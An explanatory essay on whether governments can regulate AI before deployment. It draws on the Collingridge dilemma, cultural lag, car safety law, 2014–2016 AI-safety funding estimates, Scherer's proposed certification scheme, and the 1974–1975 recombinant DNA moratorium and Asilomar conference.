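# Does Governance Always Follow Technology? Whether AI Can Be Regulated Before It Is Deployed

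## What it means to regulate a technology before it is deployed

Governments eventually regulate most important technologies. They license drivers, inspect reactors and decide which medicines a pharmacy may sell. The timing varies a great deal, and the reference point for measuring it is deployment, when someone makes a technology available for real use. For a medicine, that is the first sale. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it can be public release or the day the developer starts using the system within its own company, which people in the field call internal deployment.

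Most industries are subject to both ex ante and ex post regulation. Ex ante regulation sets requirements that a developer must meet before releasing a product or beginning an activity, such as obtaining a licence or passing a test. Ex post regulation applies once the product is in use or has done harm, and includes liability (a court orders the maker to pay damages), penalties, and new rules for products already on the market.

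A common view in technology policy is that governance follows deployment, so ex ante governance hardly ever arrives in time. In 2015, many people who worried about advanced AI more or less assumed this. The view conflates three claims, and evidence against one may not refute the others.

### Three readings of the claim

The mildest reading of the claim that governance follows technology is historical, meaning that law has usually come after the technology. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, describes this as "a classic pattern". In his foreword to the essay collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), the philosopher Peter French wrote that ethics and law "have typically lagged far behind technological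 change". A single exception does not refute a claim about what typically happens. To refute it, someone would have to list technologies without looking at how the law had treated them, date the first binding rule for each, and find early rules about as often as late ones. Famous cases would be a biased sample, since an early rule often becomes famous for being early.

A stronger reading is that visible harm causes institutions to act, and that they do not act until it appears. Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, gives a recent example from finance. Before 2017, governments considered the technology behind cryptocurrencies too immature to regulate, and they began to reconsider only when start-ups raised large sums by selling new digital tokens. The collapse of the trading platform FTX in late 2022 then persuaded many regulators that they had to regulate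 the sector. This example supports the stronger reading only partly, because a boom in token sales is a sign of scale more than of harm, and the European Commission had proposed its law on crypto-assets in 2020, two years before FTX failed.

A rule written before a product is deployed may still be a response to a disaster with an older product, so its date alone doesn't refute theView that visible harm causes regulation. The evidence that matters is what the rule-makers were reacting to. A single rule based purely on a forecast would disprove the claim that institutions act *only* on visible harm. But most people who hold this view seem to mean that institutions strongly tend to act this way, and it would take a series of such rules to challenge that.

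The strongest reading of the claim that governance always follows technology is that institutions *cannot* act earlier because they lack the knowledge or the power. One counterexample refutes this if the rule bound people before anyone deployed the technology, restricted something they wanted to do, and was obeyed. A ban on something nobody wants to build proves very little. Even a good counterexample leaves the broader historical pattern of late regulation intact. But people tend to infer from "law has always been late" that "law will always be late", and that inference needs an argument.

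### The Collingridge dilemma

The most common argument about the timing of regulation comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the effects will occur and still be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely coincide. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about the harm to justify changing it. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called the early difficulty the prediction horn and the late one the control horn. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) presents the two horns as a formal argument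 that attempts at control fail either because forecasts are unreliable or because the technology has become rigid.

A technology becomes rigid for several reasons. Other technologies come to depend on it, so changing it means changing many others. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, stresses that companies and users acquire a stake in the existing technology and defend it. Collingridge also described a trap in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners forecast growing demand for electricity and build power stations to meet it. Consumers then adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast.

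Collingridge called control "difficult, and not rarely impossible", which leaves room for exceptions. He gave up on forecasting and focused on the control side of the dilemma. Since mistakes are certain and nobody can say which ones, he advised choosing "corrigible" decisions, meaning those where people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at small cost. This favours many small power plants over a few giant ones, low fixed costs, several technical options at once, and continuous monitoring. He admitted that flexibility is expensive, since a system of small units, for example, gives up economies of scale.

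Croy objects that the remedy requires the foresight Collingridge had ruled out. Flexibility costs money, so a developer must decide how much to spend on it, and that depends on how bad the unforeseen mistakes will be. Someone who in 1908 could not imagine what cars would do to the air could not have judged how much to spend on monitoring it either. Under complete ignorance, Croy argues, one might as well pick a path at random. This seems to defeat corrigibility as a replacement for prediction, but it is a weaker objection to the modest version Croy ends up defending, in which developers always keep some easily reversible options among the alternatives. Foresight also comes in degrees. People in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of the electric car than people in 1908 could about the car.

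Parson also disputes the prediction horn of the dilemma, on the grounds that a new technology need not bring a new kind of harm. "Even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table", he writes, and chemists can work out what a novel engine will emit. He counts such pollution control among the successes of the previous forty years, along with civil aviation and (more contentiously) nuclear power, where engineers could not foresee every failure but built in layers of backup. He therefore thinks history has refuted the extreme version of the dilemma.

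In most of the pollution cases, control came late but caught up. "We put millions of dirty cars on the road first", Parson says, and only then started cleaning them up. These cases are evidence that late control can work, which counts against the control horn, but they offer little evidence about early control.

Parson's better evidence for early action comes from scientific research, where funding agencies can attach conditions or halt the work. While two large particle colliders were being built, experts assessed whether collisions inside them might start a process that would destroy the Earth, and became confident enough to let the experiments go ahead. Parson concedes that such a review could be seen as either sound judgement or a formality followed by luck. He lists AI, however, among the technologies that are hard to manage, because the term covers so many different things that a rule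 for AI can easily apply to the wrong ones.

### The pacing problem

Collingridge's difficulty would remain even if parliaments could legislate overnight. The pacing problem, by contrast, is the complaint that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. It has its origins in "cultural lag", a hypothesis that the American sociologist William F. Ogburn put forward in 1922. He proposed that material things such as machines and railways tend to change first, and that the laws and customs that fit them follow after a delay.

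Ogburn's example was industrial accidents in the United States. He estimated that by some time between 1850 and 1870, machinery was injuring enough workers to justify near-automatic compensation. Injured workers instead had to rely on the old law of negligence, under which an employer could avoid paying by showing that a fellow worker had caused the accident. No state had a compensation law in force before 1910, but forty had one by 1920. Ogburn dated the legal adjustment to about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

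Germany and Austria, however, had passed compensation laws in the 1880s, so laws followed similar machines after very different delays. This suggests that politics mattered as much as the pace of invention. The starting date was also partly a guess, because Ogburn had no accident statistics for 1870 and applied a 1913 death rate to the 1870 workforce. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of the idea's reception, critics attacked cultural lag as subjective, but many intellectuals kept using it. Ogburn declined to call the lag universal. He thought it conceivable that society could adapt before a change, given a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

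Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, updated the idea and made it more pessimistic. He argued that technology is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down, so some problems fall under obsolete rules and others under none. One of his examples of an obsolete rule comes from an American air-pollution statute, in which Congress tied compliance requirements to a particular ozone standard even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep updating the standard. He has also pointed to nanotechnology as an example of missing rules. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalled people insisting fifteen years earlier that only binding law would be adequate, yet the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

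Marchant prefers soft law, meaning guidelines, codes and private standards that nobody can directly enforce in court. Its record is mixed. Of the 634 soft-law programmes for AI that he and a colleague collected, about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised.

The ozone case shows that a rule adopted early enough can still become outdated. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 29 European AI experts in 2024 about the durability of AI law. The experts broadly agreed that whether the law stays useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical detail.

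### Acting without certainty

An ex ante rule depends at least partly on a forecast, and forecasts of harm from new technology are seldom certain. The precautionary principle is a position on how to act under that uncertainty. Its standard text is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, adopted by governments at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

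This is the weak form of the principle. It removes an excuse for waiting but does not oblige anyone to act on every suspicion. The threat must be serious, the measure must be worth its cost, and states apply the principle "according to their capabilities". Stronger forms put the burden of proof on the developer.

Suppose a company wants to sell a new pesticide, one laboratory study suggests that it harms bees, and nobody has any field evidence. Under the weak form of the precautionary principle, the government may restrict the pesticide without waiting for field evidence. Under a strong form, it must keep the pesticide off the market until the company has shown that it is safe. Critics say no company can fully meet that demand. Approval regulation, which bars anyone from releasing a product until a public authority permits it, applies a version of the strong form with a fixed standard for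 how much proof is enough.

### Cars, 1908 to 1966

Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the car. In 1908, he pointed out, manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen the trouble with air pollution or leaded petrol.

In July 1908, according to Hansard (1908), the record of debates in the British Parliament, a member of the Commons asked whether the government would warn manufacturers that after a certain day it would register no car capable of exceeding twenty miles an hour. Another member suggested fifteen, citing dust and damage to road surfaces. Either limit would have been a drastic ex ante design rule for every new car. Dust came up again nine days later in the House of Lords, where Hansard records a speech about cottagers who lost their Sunday afternoons to it. In this case, Collingridge was right that a technology's harms are hard to predict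 early on, since these politicians were focused on a minor one. Yet the rule would very likely have saved lives, because slower cars kill fewer people, which shows that a rule can be useful for reasons its proposers never considered.

The difficulty of predicting harm does not explain why the United States took so long to regulate car design, because the deaths were known by the 1920s. *Man and the Motor*, a newspaper article of February 1926, gave the American toll for 1924 as 19,000 dead and 450,000 injured. Congress passed the first general federal law on the safety of car design, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, in 1966, fifty-eight years after the Model T and forty-two years after 1924. Some of the delay may have come from not knowing how to make cars safer.

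The history of the car also fits the causal reading poorly. Visible harm may have been necessary for the law of 1966, but it was plainly not sufficient, because the harm had been visible for four decades before the law passed. The law also came when cars were about as hard to dislodge as a technology gets. *Putting the Car Before the Horse* (2024) places the peak of American car culture in the 1950s and 1960s. Cars were regulated even though control was expensive and slow, as Collingridge said it would be.

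### Placing a rule in time

Measuring lag in years from deployment has a blind spot. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, writing about robots that run on general AI models, defines the lag as the delay between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response able to deal with it. A clock that starts at deployment cannot register a rule that was there first. People can also argue endlessly about when the clock should start, as Ogburn's case shows. An ordering with four positions is cruder and avoids most of this:

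1. **Before the capability exists.** Nobody can yet do what the rule restricts.
2. **Before deployment.** Somebody can do it, in a laboratory or with a prototype, but nobody has made it available for real use.
3. **After deployment, before serious harm.** People use the technology, and the case for the rule still rests on what might happen.
4. **After serious harm.** The rule answers damage that has already occurred.

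Liu does not count public statements or preliminary consultations as ending a lag. Similarly, a rule's position here depends on the date when people had to obey it or, for a voluntary halt, the date when they actually stopped. American car safety law belongs at position 4. The 1908 speed cap would have been at position 3, or at position 4 if we count the people cars had already killed by then.

A rule is early for a class of technology if it precedes the whole technology, and early for a product if it precedes each new item, even when the class is old. The 1966 law came very late for cars as a class, but once the standards under it took effect, manufacturers had to certify that a new car met them before selling it, so the rule was early for each new model.

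Regulating a new product before it is deployed is much easier than regulating a new class of technology before it is deployed, because regulators have already seen older products in the class cause harm and know what to test for. Because this kind of regulation draws on earlier harm, it is poor evidence against the claim that harm drives regulation. It also protects people only to the extent that the new product resembles earlier ones. Parson expects newly discovered mechanisms of harm to cause more difficulty and delay than new technologies as such. Manufacturers had been producing CFC refrigerants on a large scale for decades before two chemists worked out in 1974 that they destroy the ozone layer, and no test based on earlier experience would have detected this.

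AI is already in daily use, so it is too late to regulate the technology as a whole before deployment. A legislature can still regulate the next frontier model, a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, before it is deployed. How much protection this provides depends on how far that model differs from earlier ones.

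## The view in 2015: little safety money and no institution able to act first

By 2015, a small group of researchers and donors worried that people might one day lose control of a very capable AI system. Many of them expected companies to spend far more on making AI capable than anyone would spend on making it safe. They also expected governments to write rules only once AI was in wide use, and no institution to act before then.

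Nobody seems to have published this view as a whole. Its parts appear in separate texts from 2014 to 2017, and some people who held one part rejected another.

### Who believed what

Many people came to the subject through *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book has little about government. In *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Brundage admired Bostrom's analysis of the risks but found few concrete proposals for acting on them. Bostrom recommended that society slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but gave little guidance on which to pick or how to do it.

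The belief that safety work had little money came from looking at budgets. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), a report by the American charity evaluator GiveWell, found that very few researchers were working on these risks. The two best-known groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, each had a budget of about $1 million a year.

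The belief that institutions lag behind technology reached well beyond people worried about superintelligence. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reported on a December 2015 symposium at which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, speaking about jobs, told AI researchers that skills, organisations and institutions were not keeping up with technology.

Scott Alexander came closest to the whole view in *Should AI Be Open?*, which he wrote on his blog Slate Star Codex just after OpenAI launched in December 2015. He pictured AI development as a race between a careful developer, who spends years testing, and a careless one, who finishes first by skipping the tests. People in the field had given him the impression that the race was already speeding up, and he feared that "cooperation problems are too hard for us".

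Yet Alexander thought governments could deal with some AI problems. If someone used AI to exploit people, he wrote, the government could pass a complicated regulation against it. He feared a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system goes from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond human intelligence in about a month, which is faster than any legislature works. His doubts about regulation therefore depended heavily on his forecast of how fast AI could improve. So far AI has improved over years and in public view, which has given legislatures more time than he feared they would have, although developers really are racing each other.

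### What safety work cost from 2014 to 2016

Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2017) estimated spending by organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, meaning the risk that AI far more intelligent than people would destroy humanity or its prospects. The totals were $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and about $6.6 million in 2016. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute accounted for nearly all of the 2014 total. By 2016 more than fifty organisations had some kind of safety programme.

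Farquhar included projects that described themselves as AI safety work or that people in the field pointed out to him. If an organisation worked only partly on safety, he counted part of its budget. He assigned money to the year when the work took place, because grants take months to pass through university bureaucracy. Companies did not give him budgets, so he used conversations to estimate how many of their researchers worked on safety and multiplied that number by $300,000, which he called a very loose approximation.

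He thought the totals probably exaggerated the growth in safety work. A researcher who moved from a thinly funded non-profit to OpenAI could count for about ten times as much spending without doing ten times as much work. The totals also leave out mainstream computer science research on checking and controlling software, some of which may have been useful for safety.

Much of the growth came from one donor. In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit in Boston, to distribute to researchers. More than 300 applicants asked for nearly $100 million, according to GiveWell. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* records that the first round awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers. Farquhar assumed that grantees spent 37 per cent of their money in 2016, or about $2.4 million, which was more than a third of his total for that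 year.

The grants covered a wide range of work. One team built toy models of "corrigible" agents, which have no incentive to resist when programmers correct their goals. Another studied systems that do what a human operator would have done if asked. The grants also funded a Washington meeting on AI and employment, and a risk model of superintelligence that included the effect of governments requiring safety measures.

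### How lopsided the spending was

People usually show the imbalance by comparing safety spending with investment in AI. *Funding of AI Research*, a page from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, cites data company CB Insights' figure of about $5 billion invested in AI start-ups in 2016, across 658 deals. That is roughly $760 for every dollar of safety spending, using Farquhar's figure of $6.56 million.

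Farquhar's figure is money spent on work during the year, while the CB Insights figure is money that companies raised in exchange for shares (or for loans that can turn into shares), which a start-up may take years to spend. The CB Insights figure includes firms that only applied existing AI to advertising or health care, which inflates it as a measure of capability research. But it leaves out the research budgets of Google, Facebook and other large companies, which were probably the main force behind progress in AI. The ratio could therefore be much too high or much too low.

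Public research funding is a closer match because, like safety funding, it pays for research during the year. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) expected to spend about $195 million in 2016 on the division that covers AI. Robust Intelligence, the core AI programme, is one of three in the division. If it received a third of the money, an assumption AI Impacts quotes for an earlier year, its share would be about $65 million.

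| Spending in 2016 | Amount | For each dollar of safety spending |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI start-ups, worldwide | about $5 billion | about $760 |
| NSF division that includes AI | about $195 million | about $30 |
| NSF's core AI programme, if it received a third | about $65 million | about $10 |

Even the smallest of these ratios supports the claim that safety was a minor activity. But "1 to 760" is too precise, and it makes an argument about share prices look like a measurement of research.

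Deciding what counted as safety money was also hard. Conn listed OpenAI's launch, with $1 billion in pledges, among the year's big events for AI safety research. A year later, Farquhar thought that OpenAI and Google Brain, a Google research group, probably had the equivalent of 0.5 to 1.5 full-time safety researchers. At $300,000 per researcher, that is less than $500,000.

### Should not, or could not

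In 2015 and 2016, some people thought that governments should not regulate AI yet, and others doubted that governments could. Only the second view supports the claim that governance always follows technology.

GiveWell thought that "advocating for regulation would be premature", because nobody understood the risks or the policy options well. It also considered whether funding safety research might cause premature regulation by drawing attention to the risks, but guessed that more careful thought would make bad regulation less likely. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that grew out of this work, later noted on its copy of the page that its thinking had changed.

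The official reports of 2016 were cautious too. The first panel of Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study of AI concluded in *Guidelines for the Future* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) that trying to regulate "AI" in general would be misguided, since AI has no clear definition and its risks differ from one use to another. Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* endorsed that conclusion. But the panel did ask for existing regulatory regimes to adapt as AI spread through industry, in a passage that ACM SIGAI's *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* reprints.

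The White House published its own report on October 12, 2016 (Inside Privacy, *White House releases report on the future of artificial intelligence*). It called broad regulation of AI research or practice "inadvisable at this time". The American Action Forum, a think tank that had argued the same in its submission, quoted the line approvingly. Most people who sent the White House comments thought that existing rules, adapted where necessary, were enough, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Smart Regulations* (2016). They were thinking of products such as cars and aircraft, which already had regulators. That reasoning doesn't apply to a general-purpose system that no regulator is responsible for.

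Another reason to wait was that forecasts were unreliable. The American Action Forum's *Understanding calls for regulating artificial intelligence* cites a large review in which technology forecasts more than a decade ahead were barely more accurate than a coin flip. This is evidence of Collingridge's prediction problem, and it counts equally against confident predictions of safety and of danger. At the December symposium, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about travel to Alpha Centauri. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google's DeepMind, answered that researchers should prepare the technical, social and legal groundwork before they needed it.

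People who warned against premature regulation must have thought governments could regulate early, or they would have had no reason to warn against it. Their advice may also have helped cause the delay that others considered inevitable.

### Scherer on why AI is hard to regulate in advance

Scherer (2016), a practising lawyer, made the most careful argument that governments might be unable to regulate AI early. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, he found almost no law specific to AI beyond a few state rules on driverless cars and drones, and very little legal scholarship on what such law should contain. He posted a first version of the paper in May 2015.

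Scherer argued that the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century were fairly easy to find. A nuclear plant or a chemical works needs large buildings, expensive equipment and people on site, so a regulator knows who is responsible and where they are. AI development differs in four ways:

- **Discreet.** A person can write AI software on an ordinary computer, with little that an inspector could see.
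- **Diffuse.** People in many countries can work on one project. On a single day in April 2015, nine people made nineteen changes to scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, and their profiles placed them in at least four countries.
- **Discrete.** Developers combine components that other people made earlier for other purposes, without any coordination between them.
- **Opaque.** Outsiders may be unable to see how a system works. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together.

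Developers might leave a country that regulated strictly. Scherer cites the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who argued in the early 1990s that a law against human-level AI "merely assures that someone else" will get it first.

He also doubted that agencies would use their power to act early. Before making a rule, a US federal agency must analyse the rule's effects, get approval from a White House office and invite public comment. By the time the rule takes effect, the product may already have caused harm or become obsolete. The agency's experts may understand the current generation of AI but not the next. And releasing some systems to the public may be the only way to learn which are dangerous.

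Yet Scherer concluded that effective regulation was possible. Important AI will not necessarily come from a dorm room, even though someone can build AI in one. Google had paid $500 million for DeepMind in January 2014, more than 280 times what the safety field spent that year, and other large companies were also investing heavily. Scherer wrote that if computing power turned out to be crucial, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years.

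Computing power did turn out to be crucial. Companies train frontier models in huge data centres that are hard to hide, so Scherer's first two problems apply much less to the initial training of such a model. The problems return once a developer publishes the trained model for anyone to download and modify. Opacity also remains a problem, since even a model's developers only partly understand its inner workings.

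### A certificate instead of a licence

Scherer proposed an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but certification would change who pays when something goes wrong.

A developer seeking a certificate would first test the system in a closed environment under the agency's rules. It would then give the agency the complete source code, the test results and anything else relevant to safety, and the agency would run its own tests. Anyone injured by a certified system would have to prove negligence, meaning that the company had failed to take reasonable care. If the system was uncertified, the company would be liable however careful it had been, and the victim could recover the full amount from any firm in the chain of development and sale.

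Suppose two companies sell similar AI systems for managing warehouses, but only one system is certified. Each system drops a pallet on a worker. The worker injured by the certified system must show that the company did something wrong, while the other need only show that the system caused the injury. An insurer would charge the company without a certificate more, and its distributors might refuse the product. Scherer hoped that this pressure would achieve most of what a ban would, without suppressing innovation.

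The scheme combines testing before any harm occurs with a penalty afterwards. It would probably work best for harms like the dropped pallet, which are common enough to insure and small enough for a company to pay for. It would do much less about a catastrophe, because no company could pay the damages and there might be no court to award them. Scherer says that rules that apply after the event may fail against catastrophic risk, and that if AI poses such a risk, a stricter regime, like the one for approving new medicines, might be necessary.

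### The people who wanted rules early

Some prominent people in technology asked for AI regulation before any serious harm had occurred. In a 2014 interview at MIT that Scherer quotes, Musk called AI probably the biggest existential threat and said he was increasingly inclined to support "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". In July 2017 he told a meeting of US state governors that regulators normally arrive years after the damage and the public outcry, which would be too late for AI. Musk therefore accepted that law has historically followed harm, and argued that AI should be an exception for that reason.

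In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked the US and all other governments to regulate its development. He wanted companies to periodically show their current capabilities to a new agency. Past a certain point, he suggested, developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, submit parts of their code to outside review, and get a person's approval for each round of a system's self-improvement.

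Altman expected such rules to influence developers through their funders, because most investors and large companies do not want to break major laws. He did not think a little regulation would make the US lose its lead, but he was "not very optimistic" that the safeguards would prevent anything except accidents. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) appeared the same week as the proposal, and its title suggests that the outlet already saw many others calling for regulation. Later that year, thousands of researchers signed an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

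The supporters and the sceptics of early regulation knew one another. Altman thanked Holden Karnofsky, the co-founder of GiveWell, for reading drafts of his posts, and gave special thanks to Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to GiveWell and later the head of Anthropic. Five months later, GiveWell advised against advocating regulation. Reading a draft isn't endorsing it, but these people had seen the same arguments and still disagreed about when governments should act.

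### Had anyone acted early before?

Katja Grace, who researched the prospects for AI, looked for historical precedents in 2015. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced her study of the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. She wanted to check whether scientists there had really prevented a danger in advance, as people often say.

Her other study was of the physicist Leo Szilárd. *Examples of early action on risks*, by AI Impacts, recounts that Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934 and foresaw its use in explosives, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. The British War Office refused his request to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty agreed in 1936. In 1939 and 1940 he persuaded many physicists and journal editors to withhold findings on fission, to avoid helping Germany build a bomb.

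Both efforts began before the capability existed, which is the earliest position in the ordering above. The Admiralty acted on a speculative forecast nine years before the first atomic bomb, which counts against the claim that institutions cannot act early. It is weaker evidence that they will restrain a technology, because the Admiralty only kept a document secret, which navies do routinely, and nobody had to stop building anything. Szilárd also worked with Albert Einstein on the 1939 letter that urged President Roosevelt to pursue the bomb.

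AI Impacts' broader purpose in collecting such cases was to examine critics' suggestion that AI safety belongs to a class of efforts that seldom succeed. In these efforts, people act on a complicated prediction about an unfamiliar danger at least fifteen years ahead, while leading scientists are unconcerned. The people who act get little feedback, and their solution has few other uses. A shortage of successes would justify pessimism if many such efforts had failed, but not if hardly anyone had tried. AI Impacts collected cases only from the early history of nuclear weapons, far too few to tell which explanation is right.

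### Whether safety funding has caught up

"Safety money trails capability money" can mean that the gap in dollars is growing or that safety's share is shrinking. From 2015 to 2016 the gap grew, but safety's share rose. AI start-ups raised about 60 per cent more in 2016 than in 2015, so the 2015 figure was around $3.1 billion. That was $950 for each dollar of safety spending, compared with $760 in 2016. Safety spending doubled in 2016, but doubling was easier because it started at only $3 million, and Musk's gift explains most of the increase.

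Safety funding has grown greatly since 2016. In February 2025, the foundation that grew out of GiveWell's work said it expected to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. That July, the British government's AI Security Institute and several partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Together, the two programmes come to about $60 million, nine times the total Farquhar counted for 2016.

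Investment in AI has also grown. Microsoft said in January 2025 that it would spend about $80 billion on data centres for AI in one financial year, sixteen times what all AI start-ups raised in 2016. Keeping the 2016 ratio of safety spending to investment would require about $105 million a year for Microsoft's spending alone, and several other companies spend on a similar scale. The comparison is rough, because data centres are a different kind of expense from start-up shares and some of their computing power goes to safety research. Still, philanthropists and governments seem unlikely to have raised safety's share by much, if at all.

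The AI companies' own safety work could change that answer, but it is the hardest part to count. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. The share may be quite large if all such work counts as safety, but it is probably small if only work that no customer would pay for counts. In 2016, Farquhar could reach a rough figure by asking around about a handful of researchers, but nobody could do the same for companies whose safety and product staff work on the same models.

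The belief about safety money was partly right. Safety funding did not stay tiny in absolute terms, but capability spending grew so fast that the imbalance between the two probably remains.

### Whether low safety funding prevents regulation

Low safety funding is poor evidence that governments cannot regulate early. Research grants do not pay for legislation, and an approval regime can make developers pay for the tests, as Scherer's scheme would. Scherer also thought that private investment would far exceed any likely public spending on safety research, and that developers would be free to ignore the results unless they were encouraged or required to use them. On that reasoning, scarce safety money strengthens the case for regulation.

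A shortage of research limits what a rule can require. Altman wanted the first superhuman system to be unable to harm humanity, directly or indirectly, but admitted that nobody knew how to build such a system. A legislature could have made this a legal requirement in 2015, but no developer could have shown that it complied. His proposal that companies show regulators their current capabilities needed much less new science. Early rules requiring reporting and inspection were therefore more feasible than rules requiring proof of safety.

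Spending on capabilities may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of spending on safety. Scherer notes that wealthy firms have more influence over legislatures, agencies and courts because they can afford more lobbyists, lawyers and experts. An industry that raises $5 billion a year can resist a rule it dislikes, however much anyone spends on alignment research.

The shortage of funding for AI strategy, the part of the field closest to policy, probably did make early regulation harder. Farquhar found that strategy budgets grew by only about 20 per cent in 2016, while the field's total budget doubled. He warned that this could leave gaps in the guidance available to policymakers. A legislator who wanted to regulate advanced AI that year could have started from Scherer's outline or Altman's list, but would have found few people whose job was to turn either into a bill.

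## Recombinant DNA: scientists pause their own research, 1974 to 1976

The Asilomar meeting, which Katja Grace chose as a test case for early action, was one step in an effort by biologists to make their own experiments safe. The effort began with a voluntary pause in 1974 and led to US government rules in 1976. By then, no company had sold a product made with recombinant DNA, and nobody knew of anyone the technique had harmed.

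### What biologists could do, and what they feared

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Certain enzymes cut DNA and leave ends that stick together, so a piece from a frog can attach to a piece from a bacterium. A biologist typically joins the foreign piece to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply, and puts the plasmid into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria then copy the foreign gene along with their own DNA. If the gene carries the instructions for a useful protein, such as insulin, the bacteria may produce that too.

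Much of the worry came from the use of *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human intestine and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a cancer-causing monkey virus to bacterial DNA. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, objected that if these molecules got into *E. coli*, they might endanger laboratory workers. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg stopped because he couldn't be certain that he and his staff were safe. Many of those taking up such work were biochemists who treated viruses as chemical reagents and had little training in handling germs.

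By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had made the technique much easier and used it to give *E. coli* resistance to an antibiotic. Biologists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg.

### The letter of July 1974

Berg's committee published its answer in the journal *Science* as a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Its eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

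- giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the pause would delay or prevent some worthwhile experiments.

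Nobody had the power to enforce this moratorium, but Grace (2015) found in *The Asilomar Conference* that scientists universally observed it, even those who disagreed with it. The committee had kept its list short partly to make it acceptable.

The word "universally" can only describe laboratories whose work other scientists could see. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb (2025) writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

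### Matching precautions to risk

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end the pause. Watson had changed his mind since signing the letter and heckled, saying that nobody could even measure the risks. The organisers dealt with this by ranking experiments roughly by risk and demanding more protection for the riskier ones. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of protection.

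| Estimated risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal into bacteria | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth; access for staff only |
| Moderate | Putting unsorted DNA from a mammal into bacteria | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inward; weakened bacteria |
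| High | Making an already dangerous germ resistant to more drugs | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of exhaust air and waste |

A biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of rabbit DNA needed a moderate-risk laboratory, because the pieces might include a hidden virus. She could move to a low-risk laboratory once she had purified a single gene, knew what it did and could judge it harmless.

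The weakened bacteria were a second barrier. Geneticists at the meeting realised that they could breed strains that would struggle to survive outside a laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The participants thought no available precaution was good enough for a few experiments, including copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

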